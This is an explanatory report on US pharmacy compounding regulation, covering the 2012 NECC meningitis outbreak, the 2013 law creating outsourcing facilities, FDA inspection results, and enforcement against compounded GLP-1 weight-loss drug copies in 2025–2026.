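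The FDA concluded that section 503A was invalid, and in May 2002 it returned to using a guide. The new guide listed nine factors, including commercial-scale equipment, sales to others who would resell the drugs, and copies of available products. It left less significant violations to the states. In 2004 ten more pharmacies sued, this time in Texas, and a district court there held that compounded drugs weren't new drugs at all. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision in July 2008, according to the FDA's *Medical Center Pharmacy v. Mukasey*. The appeals court held that compounded drugs were new drugs and that section 503A was still in force, except for its advertising limits.

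The section was valid in three states and void in nine, and its status in the rest of the country was unsettled. The FDA applied it in the three states and to the pharmacies that had sued, and used its 2002 guide everywhere else.

*FDA oversight of drug manufacturing and compounding* (Wosińska, Auchincloss and Bernstein, 2024) describes how stricter standards for sterile compounding, published in 2004, led many hospitals to stop making such drugs themselves and buy them from outside firms. These firms made large batches, often without a prescription for any particular patient. They weren't much like pharmacies, but hospitals had come to depend on them, and none was likely to seek approval for every mixture it sold. Hamburg testified that if the FDA charged such a firm with selling unapproved drugs, the firm would have to get a prescription for each patient or stop selling, and hospitals could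 run short.

### The 2012 meningitis outbreak

In September 2012, health officials in Tennessee were investigating six cases of fungal meningitis at one surgical center in Nashville. All six patients had received spinal injections of preservative-free methylprednisolone acetate, a steroid that doctors use to treat pain and swelling. The New England Compounding Center (NECC), a pharmacy in Framingham, Massachusetts, had made the drug.

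In *Estimated Deaths and Illnesses Averted During Fungal Meningitis Outbreak*, Smith, Derado and colleagues (2015) used NECC's shipping records to reconstruct the outbreak. The firm had sent 17,675 vials from three contaminated lots to 75 facilities in 23 states, potentially exposing 13,534 people. The main cause of the infections was *Exserohilum rostratum*, a common mold that doctors had rarely treated.

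The count of victims rose for more than a year because the infection develops slowly. The figures below come from Senate testimony and a 2013 statement by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and from a journal article, *Fungal infections associated with contaminated methylprednisolone injections*.

| Date of count | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| November 14, 2012 | 461 | 32 |
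| July 1, 2013 | 749 | 61 |
| October 23, 2013 | 751 | 64 |

The patients lived in 20 states. Two later cases brought the total to 753, according to McCotter, Smith and colleagues in *Notes from the Field*, though they weren't sure the injection had caused the last one. The number of deaths is less certain. Wosińska and colleagues put it at over 100 without giving a breakdown, and some patients may well have died after the official count stopped. In a follow-up study of 455 of the patients, 35 had died within a year of diagnosis, but the researchers attributed only 24 of those deaths to the outbreak.

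NECC recalled the three lots on September 26, the day after officials contacted it, and promptly handed over a list of the facilities that had received them. But the recall recovered only about 11% of the steroid by volume. Clinics had already used all of the oldest lot and 99% of the second. Smith and colleagues estimate that the recall still prevented 153 cases of meningitis or stroke by mid-October, and that the recall and faster diagnosis together prevented 124 deaths.

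The House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff memorandum *The Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2012) describes what inspectors then found at NECC. In one bin of 321 vials, 83 contained greenish black matter. The FDA tested 50 vials from the bin, and all were contaminated. NECC had shipped two of the lots before its sterility results came back. Its own monitoring had found excessive bacteria and mold in the clean rooms from January to September 2012, and nobody there had investigated.

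### Ten years of warnings

By 2012 the FDA had already carried out three series of inspections at NECC, and the Massachusetts pharmacy board had looked into at least twelve complaints.

In April 2002 FDA and state inspectors went to NECC after patients reacted badly to another of its steroid injections. Barry Cadden, its co-owner and chief pharmacist, told them that the firm had eight employees and filled only prescriptions for individual patients. He cooperated on the first day, but on the second he refused to hand over more records and disputed the FDA's right to be there. The inspectors knew that a retail pharmacy didn't have to give them its records, and they left without resolving the matter.

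That July, two patients in Rochester, New York, developed meningitis-like symptoms after injections of NECC's methylprednisolone acetate, the same drug that caused the outbreak ten years later. Both recovered. The FDA found bacteria in four of the 14 vials it tested. By October NECC had roughly doubled its space, and Cadden told an inspector that it planned to sell in all 50 states.

On February 5, 2003, FDA and Massachusetts officials met to decide whether NECC was a compounder or a manufacturer. They decided that the findings so far pointed to a compounder, and that the state was better placed to deal with it. The FDA's lead investigator and her supervisor disagreed. They recommended stopping production until the firm could make its products dependably, and going to court if the state wouldn't act. Cadden used the decision that May, when he wrote to the FDA that federal manufacturing standards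 didn't apply because "we are a compounding pharmacy, not a manufacturer".

The state board took until the autumn of 2004 to propose a formal reprimand and three years' probation. NECC's lawyer answered that a reprimand could be fatal to the business, because the firm held 42 licenses from other states, which might react to it. The board first refused to change its terms, but in January 2006 it settled for one year of probation, which it suspended on condition that an outside auditor check the firm. A few months later the board declared that the firm had met the conditions.

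Complaints about prescriptions were coming in at the same time. A Wisconsin pharmacist reported in April 2004 that an NECC salesperson had offered a cream for general use at a clinic and suggested putting a staff member's name on the prescription, because other institutions had used a nurse's. During a joint inspection that September, Cadden said he had no stock of an unapproved eye dye, but an inspector then found 189 vials of it in a drawer. The FDA did not send a warning letter about these matters until December 2006, and NECC disputed it within weeks. The FDA replied in October 2008, apologizing for the delay and promising to verify the corrections at a future inspection. The committee's staff found no further correspondence between them until the outbreak.

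Regulators' last chance to intervene came from Colorado, whose pharmacy board ordered NECC in April 2011 to stop supplying drugs there without individual prescriptions. FDA staff in Denver and New England exchanged emails about the order but apparently never told Massachusetts. In July 2012 a Colorado inspector who had found more NECC products in a hospital wrote directly to the director of the Massachusetts board, who ordered no investigation. NECC made the third contaminated lot in August.

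### Whether the law was to blame

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *A Continuing Investigation into the Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2015) records an April 2013 hearing on why nobody had stopped NECC. Tim Murphy, the Republican who chaired the hearing, argued that the FDA had always had the power to act, since it had inspected dozens of compounders after the outbreak even though "no law has changed". He also said the FDA had put action against NECC and its sister company on hold in 2011 and 2012 while its lawyers revised the guide. A report by the committee's Republican staff, quoted by American Medical News (2013), described inspections as "repeatedly delayed and ultimately canceled".

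Diana DeGette, the leading Democrat on the panel, agreed that the FDA had not been aggressive enough under two administrations, but blamed conflicting court decisions that encouraged pharmacies to resist. Hamburg accepted that the agency could do more with its existing powers. She added that several pharmacies had delayed or refused access to their records even during the latest inspections, and the FDA had needed warrants in two cases.

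Murphy seems to be right on the narrow legal question. NECC was shipping drugs in bulk without genuine prescriptions, which broke the conditions of section 503A where that section was valid. Where it was void, the FDA could still use the 1938 approval requirement, and courts largely supported the agency. The split between the appeals courts arose only in 2008, so it can't explain the 2003 decision. But the 2002 ruling had already left the FDA relying again on a guide of uncertain weight, and any case against a pharmacy was likely to be long and expensive. Wosińska and colleagues, two of whom are former FDA officials, think the litigation discouraged enforcement.

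Dividing oversight between the states and the FDA made it easy for regulators to do nothing. The complaints came from Idaho, Nevada, Texas, South Dakota, Iowa, Wisconsin and Colorado, while the board that could take away NECC's license was in Massachusetts. The FDA had a broader view but had classified the firm as the state's responsibility. It decided this based on incomplete records, when NECC was much smaller, and nobody seriously reconsidered the decision as the firm grew. The prescription test helped little, because NECC and its customers produced the prescriptions, and an inspector who couldn't demand the records couldn't easily tell whether a name on a prescription belonged to a real patient or a nurse.

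### What Congress chose in 2013

Hamburg asked Congress to stop forcing every firm into one of two categories. The states would continue to oversee traditional compounding, which is done for an individual patient with a prescription. "Non-traditional" compounding would have to meet federal standards, and would include any sterile drug that a firm made before receiving a prescription, or without one, and shipped to another state. The compounders' trade association had testified that the FDA's existing powers were enough.

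The Drug Quality and Security Act of 2013 deleted the advertising limits from section 503A, which settled that the rest of the section applies nationwide. It also added section 503B, which created the *outsourcing facility*, a facility that compounds sterile drugs and may make stock without individual prescriptions. In return, the facility accepts federal inspection and manufacturing standards, though its drugs still don't need approval. But a firm becomes an outsourcing facility only if it "has elected to register" (Markwordt, 2026, *Compounding 101*, an FDA presentation).

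| What the FDA asked for in April 2013 | What the law provided |
|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards for high-risk sterile compounding | Federal standards for firms that choose to register |
| An inventory of non-traditional compounders | A register of those same firms; other compounders generally don't register with the FDA |
| No copies of approved drugs except in a shortage | Adopted for outsourcing facilities; pharmacies may still make copies if not regularly or in inordinate amounts |
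| No compounding of complex products such as skin patches and most biologics | A power for the FDA to list products as too difficult to compound |
| Reports of patients harmed by compounded drugs | Required from outsourcing facilities, not from pharmacies |

Registration is voluntary, but a firm that doesn't register must meet every condition of section 503A, or its products need full approval like any other new drug. A business that openly sold sterile drugs in bulk without prescriptions would therefore have to register or break the law. NECC, however, claimed to be a pharmacy that filled prescriptions for individual patients, and a firm that makes the same claim today still answers mainly to its state.

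## What outsourcing-facility rules require and what inspections have found

A registered outsourcing facility can sell its drugs without seeking approval only if they meet all eleven conditions in section 503B, which the FDA's *Text of Compounding Quality Act* reproduces in full.

### From registration to sale

An outsourcing facility is a single address where a firm compounds at least some sterile drugs. It doesn't have to be a licensed pharmacy, but a licensed pharmacist must do or directly supervise the compounding. To register, the firm gives the FDA its name, location and contact details, says whether it plans to make drugs in shortage, and pays a fee. It must renew every year between October and December. In fiscal 2025 the fee was $21,534, or $6,488 for firms with sales of $1 million or less, according to the FDA's *Annual Report to Congress Compounding Quality Act FY 2025*. The FDA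 charged another $19,465 each time it had to return to check that a facility had fixed its problems.

An outsourcing facility can start selling before any inspector visits, but from then on it must follow the federal manufacturing standards, which cover a drug factory's building, equipment and production controls. Pharmacies generally follow less demanding standards, which their states enforce. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Market for Compounded Drugs Needs Greater Transparency and Regulatory Certainty* (2020) explains that firms that make drugs for stock face stricter standards because those drugs often sit on a shelf before use, which gives bacteria and fungi longer to grow, and because they may go to many patients in many states.

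The statute also restricts what the facility can make. The facility may start from a raw active ingredient only if the FDA has listed that ingredient as meeting a clinical need, or if the finished drug is in shortage. The FDA was still working on the list of ingredients in January 2025, more than eleven years after the law passed, and was relying on an interim policy. The ingredient must come from a registered manufacturer and have a certificate of analysis. Like a pharmacy, the facility may not make drugs that the FDA has listed as too difficult to compound or as withdrawn.

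An outsourcing facility also may not make a drug that is *essentially a copy* of an approved one. A drug that is identical or nearly identical to an approved drug counts as a copy, unless the approved drug is on the FDA's shortage list when the facility makes and ships its version and when the patient receives it. A drug made from the same raw ingredient as an approved drug also counts, unless the prescriber judges that a change makes a clinical difference for an individual patient.

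The label must carry the statements "This is a compounded drug" and "Not for resale", along with the lot number, the ingredients, the dates of compounding and expiry, and the facility's phone number. Only the facility that made a drug may sell it, though a hospital can still give it to its patients and a pharmacist can dispense it on a prescription. Because there are no wholesalers, the facility's own sales records should identify the buyers in a recall.

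Every June and December the facility tells the FDA which drugs it made in the previous six months, including each drug's strength, the source of its active ingredient and the number of units. It must also report *adverse events*, meaning harm to patients that may be connected with a drug. The FDA schedules inspections by risk, considering the facility's record, its recalls, how dangerous its products are, and whether anyone has inspected it in the last four years. Inspectors can demand records that a retail pharmacy may be entitled to withhold. The New England Compounding Center's owner withheld such records in 2002.

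| | Approved manufacturer | Outsourcing facility | Section 503A pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval of each product | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Federal manufacturing standards | Apply | Apply | Exempt; state standards apply |
| Registration with the FDA | Required | Voluntary, but needed to make stock | Not required |
| FDA inspection | On a schedule based on risk | On a schedule based on risk | At the FDA's discretion; some records may be off limits |
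| Prescription for an identified patient | Not needed to make or ship the drug | Not needed to make or ship the drug | Needed, though the pharmacy may make limited amounts ahead |
| Reports to the FDA on products made | Required | Twice a year | None |
| Adverse-event reports | Required | Required | Not required |
| Copies of approved drugs | Need their own approval, usually as generics | Banned, with exceptions for shortages and clinical differences | Not regularly or in inordinate amounts |
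| Sale through wholesalers | Allowed | Banned | Not applicable; the pharmacy dispenses for a patient |

### Whether firms that should register do

Registration is voluntary, but only registered firms may legally make drugs for stock. The 2013 act also made it an offense to intentionally falsify a prescription. A firm's incentive to register therefore depends on how much it gains from making stock and how likely it is to be caught doing so unregistered.

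The number of outsourcing facilities has grown slowly. *Drug Compounding* (2016), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, counted 60 active registrations in July 2016. FDA slides put the number at 76 in December 2019, and the FDA's *Registered Outsourcing Facilities* listed 98 on August 10, 2026. The FDA expects fewer, 87, in fiscal 2027, according to Lachman Consultants' *503B Outsourcing Facility Fee Rates for FY 2027* (2026).

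These numbers are small compared with the number of compounding pharmacies. In the 16 states that gave GAO figures for 2015, some of them estimates, about 3,900 resident pharmacies compounded sterile drugs. Most of those presumably filled individual prescriptions and had no reason to register, so the gap doesn't show that the incentive failed. The number of compounders that make stock without registering would be a better test.

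The best evidence comes from the Department of Health and Human Services inspector general's late-2017 survey of 601 hospitals, 94% of which responded. HHS OIG's *Most Hospitals Obtain Compounded Drugs From Outsourcing Facilities* (2019) reports that 89% of the hospitals that bought stock from outside compounders used only registered ones. Another 9% used both kinds, and 2% used only unregistered compounders. When choosing a supplier, 92% of hospitals considered registration extremely important. The inspector general gave the FDA the names of the unregistered compounders, and FDA inspectors confirmed that some were shipping drugs without prescriptions. Some of the inspections led to recalls.

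So the incentive seems to work fairly well on firms that sell to hospitals, because the customers help enforce it. It had little effect on hospitals that make their own stock. About 55% of the hospitals that used such drugs made at least some of them in their own pharmacies. Fewer than 2% of those hospitals had considered registering, and only one had registered. Experts told the inspector general that meeting the federal standards would initially cost $3 million to $10 million. The inspector general considered such production unlawful without registration, but the FDA had proposed in draft guidance not to object to it within certain limits.

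Less is known about doctors' offices and clinics, which the survey did not cover. The FDA's *Compounding Oversight and Compliance Actions* describes "many compounders" that inspectors found producing drugs on a large scale, much as a manufacturer would, without registration or prescriptions. It gives no total, and the FDA is unlikely to know one.

Buyers value registration, and one person told the inspector general that it showed whether a compounder "passed muster". But a firm can register by filing its details and paying the fee. It then appears on the FDA's public list, perhaps years before an inspector visits. The list marks such firms "not yet inspected", so a careful buyer can tell. An overseer who set up a register of AI modifiers would need to show just as clearly which ones had passed a test and which had only registered.

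### What the inspectors found

When FDA inspectors see significant objectionable conditions, they list them on Form 483. The form is not a final decision that the firm broke the law. For serious violations, the FDA may send a warning letter, and if that fails, it can go to court to seize drugs or stop production.

GAO collected the results of the first years of inspections. The table covers unregistered compounders, which are mostly pharmacies, from May 2012 and outsourcing facilities from March 2014. For both groups, it includes inspections through April 2016 and the resulting actions through June 2016. The 85% figure comes from Outsourcing-Pharma's *Compounding issues* (2016), a trade-press account of the GAO report.

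| | Unregistered compounders | Outsourcing facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 265 | 75 |
| Places inspected | 210 | 59 |
| Inspections prompted by a complaint or similar cause | 121 | 6 |
| Form 483s | 228, or 86% of inspections | At 85% of the facilities |
| Compounders that received warning letters | 81 | 24 |
| Voluntary recalls | 72 | 15 |
| Injunctions | 9 | 2 |

About four in ten of the places in each column received a warning letter. This isn't reassuring about the outsourcing facilities, because the FDA inspected most of them routinely but many of the others in response to complaints. But the outsourcing-facility category was new, and the FDA still described most of the firms as young and struggling with compliance in slides from a few years later.

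Inspection results as of August 2026 are not obviously better, though the two periods aren't strictly comparable. By a count of the FDA's list, inspectors had visited 58 of the 98 registered facilities, and the latest visit had produced a Form 483 at 55 of them (95%). The FDA's follow-up is probably more informative. After the latest inspections, it had sent warning letters to six of the 58 and held meetings with several others. In 34 cases it had not yet decided whether to do more, including one open since November 2023. The list shows no recalls resulting from these latest visits.

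Facilities that the FDA has already inspected get fairly regular visits. The agency told GAO in 2016 that it aimed to inspect each facility within two months of registration and then every 12 to 18 months. As of August 2026, it had inspected 55 of the 58 facilities within the previous 18 months. It made 42 inspections in fiscal 2025, up from 33 the year before, and 17 of the 42 were follow-ups on earlier problems.

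The FDA had never inspected the other 40 facilities at their registered addresses. Of these, 27 had registered more than a year earlier and 13 more than two years earlier. One in Wisconsin had been waiting for an inspection since April 2022. The FDA now promises only to inspect a facility within a reasonable time after it starts production. Some of the 40 may not have started yet, but the list doesn't show which. As of January 2017, the FDA had inspected every outsourcing facility at least once, according to HHS OIG.

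Fees from the firms paid for about 5% of what the FDA spent on overseeing outsourcing facilities in fiscal 2025, and for seven of the 122 full-time staff. That implies total spending of about $35 million, or some $360,000 for each facility that registered during the year. The total covers training and policy work as well as inspections. Even so, modest registration fees would probably fall far short of covering the costs of a similar scheme.

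Compounders recall their drugs voluntarily. FDA slides list 30 recalls of compounded drugs in fiscal 2013, 29 in 2014, 41 in 2015 and 48 in the first eleven months of 2016. These figures cover all compounders, and the rise may well mean that inspectors were finding more of the problems that had always existed. Between October 2012 and August 2016, the FDA sent four formal recall requests to firms that had already refused its recommendation to recall.

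### What inspection cannot show

An inspector examines a facility's building, staff and records to judge whether drugs made there are likely to be contaminated, mislabeled or of the wrong strength. Some outsourcing facilities make thousands of different products, and a clean inspection is some evidence that a facility can make them all properly. It doesn't show whether the products are worth making, and nobody has run trials to find out whether a particular compounded mixture works or is safe for the patients who get it.

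The FDA could use the twice-yearly product reports to decide where to look, but for years many were missing. GAO found that, as of April 2016, 40 of 59 outsourcing facilities had failed to file some or all of their reports, and the FDA had not acted against any firm solely for failing to file. The agency kept the reports it did receive in separate spreadsheets. Its staff have since used the reports to trace where facilities get certain ingredients, including opioids, according to slides from the FDA (2026).

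The FDA gets no such reports from section 503A pharmacies, and agency officials told GAO that they knew of only a small percentage of the thousands that compound drugs. These pharmacies also do not have to report adverse events, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Compounding* (2018). The FDA may therefore learn that a drug has made a patient ill only if the patient or a doctor makes the connection and volunteers a report.

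The remaining oversight falls to the states, whose capacity varied widely when GAO surveyed them. Nearly all had rules on compounding, and most inspected pharmacies. But only half collected data on which pharmacies made sterile drugs, and only one recorded how much they made. Pharmacies in that state dispensed 708,142 prescriptions for sterile compounded drugs in 2015. Doctors who compound in their own offices had even less supervision. Fewer than a fifth of the states had rules for compounding by people other than pharmacists, and 18 of the 50 that responded didn't know whether general practitioners were allowed to prepare sterile drugs.

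State and federal rules could also conflict. Twenty-seven states said their laws allowed compounding for office use, though four of them said only outsourcing facilities could do it. The FDA reads section 503A as forbidding pharmacies to supply stock for a doctor's office, so a state inspector could approve a pharmacy that was breaking federal law.

The 2013 act was meant to fix the poor communication that had helped the New England Compounding Center stay open. It requires the FDA to notify state pharmacy boards immediately when it decides that a pharmacy is violating section 503A, or when another state reports having disciplined one. In a GAO survey, now ten years old, most of the 40 states that had dealt with the FDA on compounding were satisfied with the contact. But 15 reported problems, and eight of those found it moderately or very challenging to get these notices about pharmacies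 in their own state. The FDA says some of the trouble arises because federal law bars it from sharing certain unpublished information with state officials who haven't made confidentiality commitments. Some of this has probably improved since the survey. The FDA held its thirteenth annual meeting with state regulators in fiscal 2025.

### Better quality or fewer drugs

The FDA is confident that the regime has made compounded drugs safer. Its summary of its work says that after its inspections, many compounders corrected bad practices, recalled suspect drugs or stopped making them. Hospitals moved most of their outside buying to firms that must meet federal standards. In the FDA's *Compounding Outsourcing Facilities Annual Study* (2022), which a consultant carried out, buyers called outsourcing facilities' products indispensable and thought them better made than drugs compounded to pharmacy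 standards. The study also found that compliance with the federal standards may vary between facilities.

All this makes an improvement likely, but nobody has measured it. Comparing the rate of harm before and after 2013 would require knowing how many compounded drugs patients received and how many of those drugs hurt someone, and neither figure exists for pharmacies. The near-universal Form 483s don't rule out an improvement, since a facility can be much better than an old-style bulk pharmacy and still fall short of the standards for a factory.

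Critics say the standards cost so much to meet that some drugs are no longer worth making. In GAO's survey, 23 states reported concerns about patients' access to certain compounded drugs. Typically, the concern was that outsourcing facilities wouldn't make a drug with little demand and pharmacies could no longer supply it as stock. HHS OIG found that 45% of hospitals had some difficulty getting all the stock they wanted from outside compounders. Of those, 76% had been unable to get a drug that was on the shortage list.

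The rules probably explain only part of this. The inspector general noted that a lack of raw materials can stop both outsourcing facilities and ordinary manufacturers. Investing in a shortage drug is also risky, because permission to copy it ends when the shortage does, and no one knows when that will be. There are more facilities now than in 2016, so the regulatory burden has not driven firms out of the business overall. It may still have kept out some small producers of rarely used drugs, which a count of facilities would not show.

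*Industry groups spar over FDA's proposed compounding survey* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that the outsourcing facilities' association asked for more transparent inspections, while the makers of brand-name drugs wanted more oversight of the facilities.

Members of Congress have proposed both loosening and tightening the rules. One bill, circulated by the association of state pharmacy boards (NABP, 2025), would let pharmacies supply a hospital's urgent needs without registering if the prescriber certifies a reasonable but failed attempt to get the drug from an outsourcing facility. The SAFE Drugs Act was introduced in December 2025. According to McDermott+'s *FDA declares upcoming crackdown on GLP-1 claims, importation*, it would require an inspection before an outsourcing facility starts making a new product and another at least every two years. The FDA could raise its fees to pay for these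 inspections. A pharmacy that ships more than 20 prescriptions of a drug out of state would also have to tell the FDA, which would give the agency its first regular information about the larger pharmacies that never registered.

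## How weight-loss drug copies tested the compounding rules

The ban on copying approved drugs doesn't apply while a drug is in shortage. From 2022, this exception let American compounders sell copies of two popular weight-loss drugs, semaglutide (sold by Novo Nordisk as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (sold by Eli Lilly as Zepbound). Many compounders kept selling slightly altered versions after the shortages ended. Semaglutide and tirzepatide are GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Both are still under patent and expensive, as R Street's *Compounding Pharmacies and Compounded Medications* (2026) explains, so patients who couldn't find or afford them had no approved generic.

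### From shortage to mass market

Both drugs went into shortage in 2022 because the makers couldn't meet demand. A drug on the FDA's shortage list generally doesn't count as commercially available, so a section 503A pharmacy could copy it freely. Outsourcing facilities could copy it too.

Telehealth companies turned this into a national business. They advertised online, connected customers with a prescriber, and had a compounder ship the drug. American Action Forum's *The Drug Compounding Policy Standoff* reports that in late 2024 an industry group told the FDA that patients were filling more than 200,000 prescriptions a month for copies of Wegovy. In early 2026, about a year after the shortages ended, Novo Nordisk's chief executive said about 1.5 million Americans were taking compounded GLP-1 drugs.

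Both figures come from interested parties, and they count different things, so they can't show how fast the market grew. They are still the best available, because section 503A pharmacies don't report to the FDA what they make. If the second figure is even roughly right, the market continued after the shortages ended.

### How the shortages ended

The dates below come from the FDA's running log (2026). The agency gave pharmacies about 60 days and outsourcing facilities about 90 days to stop copying the drugs. During that time, it would not act against the copying itself but could still act against unsafe products.

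| | Tirzepatide | Semaglutide |
|---|---|---|
| FDA declares the shortage over | October 2, 2024; again on December 19, 2024 | February 21, 2025 |
| Planned end of the grace period for pharmacies | February 18, 2025 | April 22, 2025 |
| Court refuses to suspend the decision | March 5, 2025 | April 24, 2025 |
| Actual end for pharmacies | March 5, 2025 | April 24, 2025 |
| End for outsourcing facilities | March 19, 2025 | May 22, 2025 |

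The outsourcing facilities' trade association challenged both decisions in a federal court in Texas. Its first lawsuit sent the tirzepatide decision back to the FDA, which reconsidered it and reached the same conclusion in December. The association then asked the court to suspend each decision while the cases continued, and the court refused both times. Even so, the lawsuits helped outsourcing facilities keep selling tirzepatide copies for five and a half months after the FDA first said the shortage was over.

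The FDA decides whether a shortage has ended by assessing whether the manufacturer can meet present and projected national demand. The agency acknowledged that patients might still find a drug out of stock locally, and those patients would have disputed that the shortage was over.

### The test for a copy

Once a drug is off the shortage list, an outsourcing facility has little to argue about. It may not make semaglutide or tirzepatide from the raw ingredient at all, because neither is on the FDA's list of ingredients that meet a clinical need. A section 503A pharmacy has more room. On April 1, 2026, the FDA restated how it decides whether such a pharmacy is unlawfully making something that is "essentially a copy":

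1. It checks whether the compounded drug has the same active ingredient as a commercially available one.
2. It compares the strengths, which must be the same, similar or easily substitutable. In the FDA's example, anything within 10% is close enough.
3. It asks whether the patient could take the available drug by the same route, such as injection.
4. If all three match, the drug is a copy unless the prescriber has documented that a change makes a significant difference for that particular patient.
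5. Even a copy is lawful if the pharmacy doesn't make it regularly or in inordinate amounts. For now, the FDA will not act against a pharmacy that fills four or fewer prescriptions for it in a calendar month.

The statement also covers mixtures. Vitamin B12 is available as an approved injection, so a shot that combines it with semaglutide may count as a copy of the two approved drugs if the amount of each is within 10% of the amount in the approved version.

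Foley & Lardner's *FDA Clarifies Policies for Pharmacy Compounders of GLP-1 Products* says this was the first time the FDA had expressly defined these terms, although the FDA attributes much of the test to earlier guidance. The law firm also notes that the statement doesn't have the force of law and doesn't specify how much a prescriber must write down to justify a change.

### When a changed dose meets a need

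Sellers responded to the end of the shortages by adding ingredients, often a B vitamin, or by offering different doses, and called the result personalized. Some patients do need a changed dose, so the same vial can be personalized medicine for one patient and a way around the rule for another.

Suppose an approved injection comes in fixed doses of 1 mg and 1.7 mg. A patient does well on 1 mg for some months, then stops losing weight, but 1.7 mg makes her vomit. Her doctor prescribes 1.3 mg and records the medical reason for the change. That dose is 30% above one approved strength and about 24% below the other, so it falls outside the 10% margin. If the approved drug came in a vial from which she could draw any amount, the FDA might still call the strengths easily substitutable, and the doctor's note would then matter.

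Now suppose a telehealth company lists 1.3 mg as the standard dose on its order form, and thousands of customers receive it. Most of them would have done equally well on 1 mg or 1.7 mg. The company chose 1.3 mg before it knew anything about them, and chose it because the approved maker doesn't sell that dose. Judged by dose alone, the product looks no more like a copy than the first patient's did. An inspector therefore has to look at how the prescriptions came about. It would count against the company if every prescription gave the same reason, if the form offered no approved strength, or if the pharmacy had made the stock before anyone asked for it.

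A dose of 1.05 mg is easier to classify. It is within 10% of an approved strength, so it is a copy unless a prescriber can explain how the extra 0.05 mg helps the patient.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FDA first targeted advertising. In September 2025, it sent more than 50 warning letters objecting to claims that compounded products were "generic" versions of the approved drugs, according to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Sends Warning Letters to More Than 50 GLP-1 Compounders and Manufacturers* (2025). Few people expected the letters to change much. The effort had felt like "compliance theater", according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA and Novo Nordisk Warned of GLP-1 Telehealth Compounding Takedown. What’s Next?* (2026).

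The 2002 Supreme Court ruling helps explain the focus on wording, because it protects truthful advertising of compounded drugs but not false or misleading claims.

The dispute escalated in early 2026, when Hims & Hers, a large telehealth company, planned to sell a compounded version of Novo Nordisk's new Wegovy pill for $49 a month. On February 6 the FDA announced it would act against unapproved GLP-1 drugs and named Hims & Hers, according to epocrates' *FDA plans crackdown on non-approved compounded GLP-1 products*. The agency said it would restrict compounders' access to the active ingredients and watch consumer advertising more closely, Close Concerns' *FDA issues 30 warning letters to telehealth companies* reports. Hims & Hers withdrew the pill. Novo Nordisk also sued the company for patent infringement, and R Street notes that the manufacturer had settled such a suit with a telehealth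 company by April.

On March 3, the FDA published another 30 letters to telehealth companies, which Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* describes as an extension of the September campaign. It posted 25 more in June. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports that some of the companies in the June group had said their drugs came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy". A company could answer any of these letters by rewriting its website and continuing to sell the same drug.

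The FDA's September 18, 2026, letter to Empower Pharmacy in Houston dealt with the drugs themselves and identified three products as apparent copies: two that combined tirzepatide with vitamin B3 and one that combined semaglutide with B12. Empower said the products met individual patients' needs. But according to *The Vitamin Alibi* (Pitts, 2026), an opinion article that calls for tougher enforcement, some of the prescriptions didn't document a significant difference, and others repeated the same justification for patient after patient.

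According to *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on a law firm's analysis, the FDA treated the large volume of production and shipments as a sign that the claimed differences were a pretext. The agency also objected to the preset menus from which telehealth prescribers chose a product. Contracts required the prescribers to use independent judgment, but the FDA considered this insufficient if the ordering process steered them to a choice somebody had already made.

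This is a sensible but slow way to test for avoidance. Inspectors visited Empower in November 2025, ten months before the letter, and had to read its prescriptions to find the repeated wording. A warning letter is also not a court ruling, and Empower had 15 working days to say how it would fix the violations.

### What the reports of harm can show

By May 31, 2026, the FDA had received 990 reports of adverse events associated with compounded semaglutide and more than 730 associated with compounded tirzepatide. EMJ GOLD's *FDA steps up crackdown on compounded GLP-1s* gives a smaller total of more than 1,150, probably from an earlier count, including 100 hospital admissions and at least 10 deaths.

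Dividing these numbers by 1.5 million patients would tell us very little about how safe the drugs are. Most pharmacies have no duty to report problems, so the FDA thinks the true number is higher. But the drugs may not have caused every reported problem, and many of the reported symptoms match the known side effects of the approved versions. We therefore can't tell from the total whether compounded drugs are more dangerous than approved ones.

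Some individual reports are more informative because they point to a cause. The FDA describes patients who measured out the wrong dose and health professionals who miscalculated one. Some of these errors may have put people in the hospital. The errors involve how a patient gets the drug out of its container, so a copy with the right active ingredient can still be riskier than the original.

Inspections have also found poor manufacturing. In FDA's *Boothwyn Pharmacy LLC* (2026), a warning letter from January, inspectors reported that the pharmacy had released a tirzepatide mixture that failed its sterility test. FDA's *ProRx LLC* (2026) concerns an outsourcing facility that recalled both drugs in October 2025 because it couldn't assure their sterility. The recalled tirzepatide lot's number contains 08062025, which looks like a date in August 2025. If so, the facility was making the drug more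 than four months after its grace period ended.

Added ingredients bring their own risks. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Safety risks in the GLP-1 market* (2026) cites an Eli Lilly study that found chemical impurities in tirzepatide mixed with vitamin B12. If the study is right, the vitamin that was supposed to make the product lawful may also have made it worse. Lilly has an obvious interest in the result, but nobody had to test the mixture before selling it, so there is little independent evidence to compare it with.

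### Price, access and the approval system

The compounders' best argument is price. Insurance often doesn't cover weight-loss drugs, and patients who can't pay the full price may realistically have to choose between a compounded drug and no drug. Such a patient could reasonably accept some extra risk. Proponents also say that compounding widens access and helps patients who need individual versions, according to *'Selling and marketing snake oil'* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026), which covers an industry conference where experts raised serious concerns about the practice.

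But many buyers don't know they are accepting it. Pitts cites a survey in which 71% of women believed that compounded GLP-1 products had to be proven safe before sale. He also cites a study of 79 websites selling these products, in which fewer than half of the sites disclosed that the drugs lacked FDA approval and more than a third stated or implied that the drugs were FDA-approved.

The price argument also conflicts with the legal one. Section 503A excuses a copy when a change makes a clinical difference to a patient, and a lower price isn't a clinical difference. If most customers buy the semaglutide and B12 mixture because it is cheap, the B12 isn't why they need it. American Action Forum argues that compounding doesn't change the insurance rules and pricing practices that make drugs expensive, and may make fixing them less urgent. That is probably true, but it doesn't help patients who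 need the drug this year.

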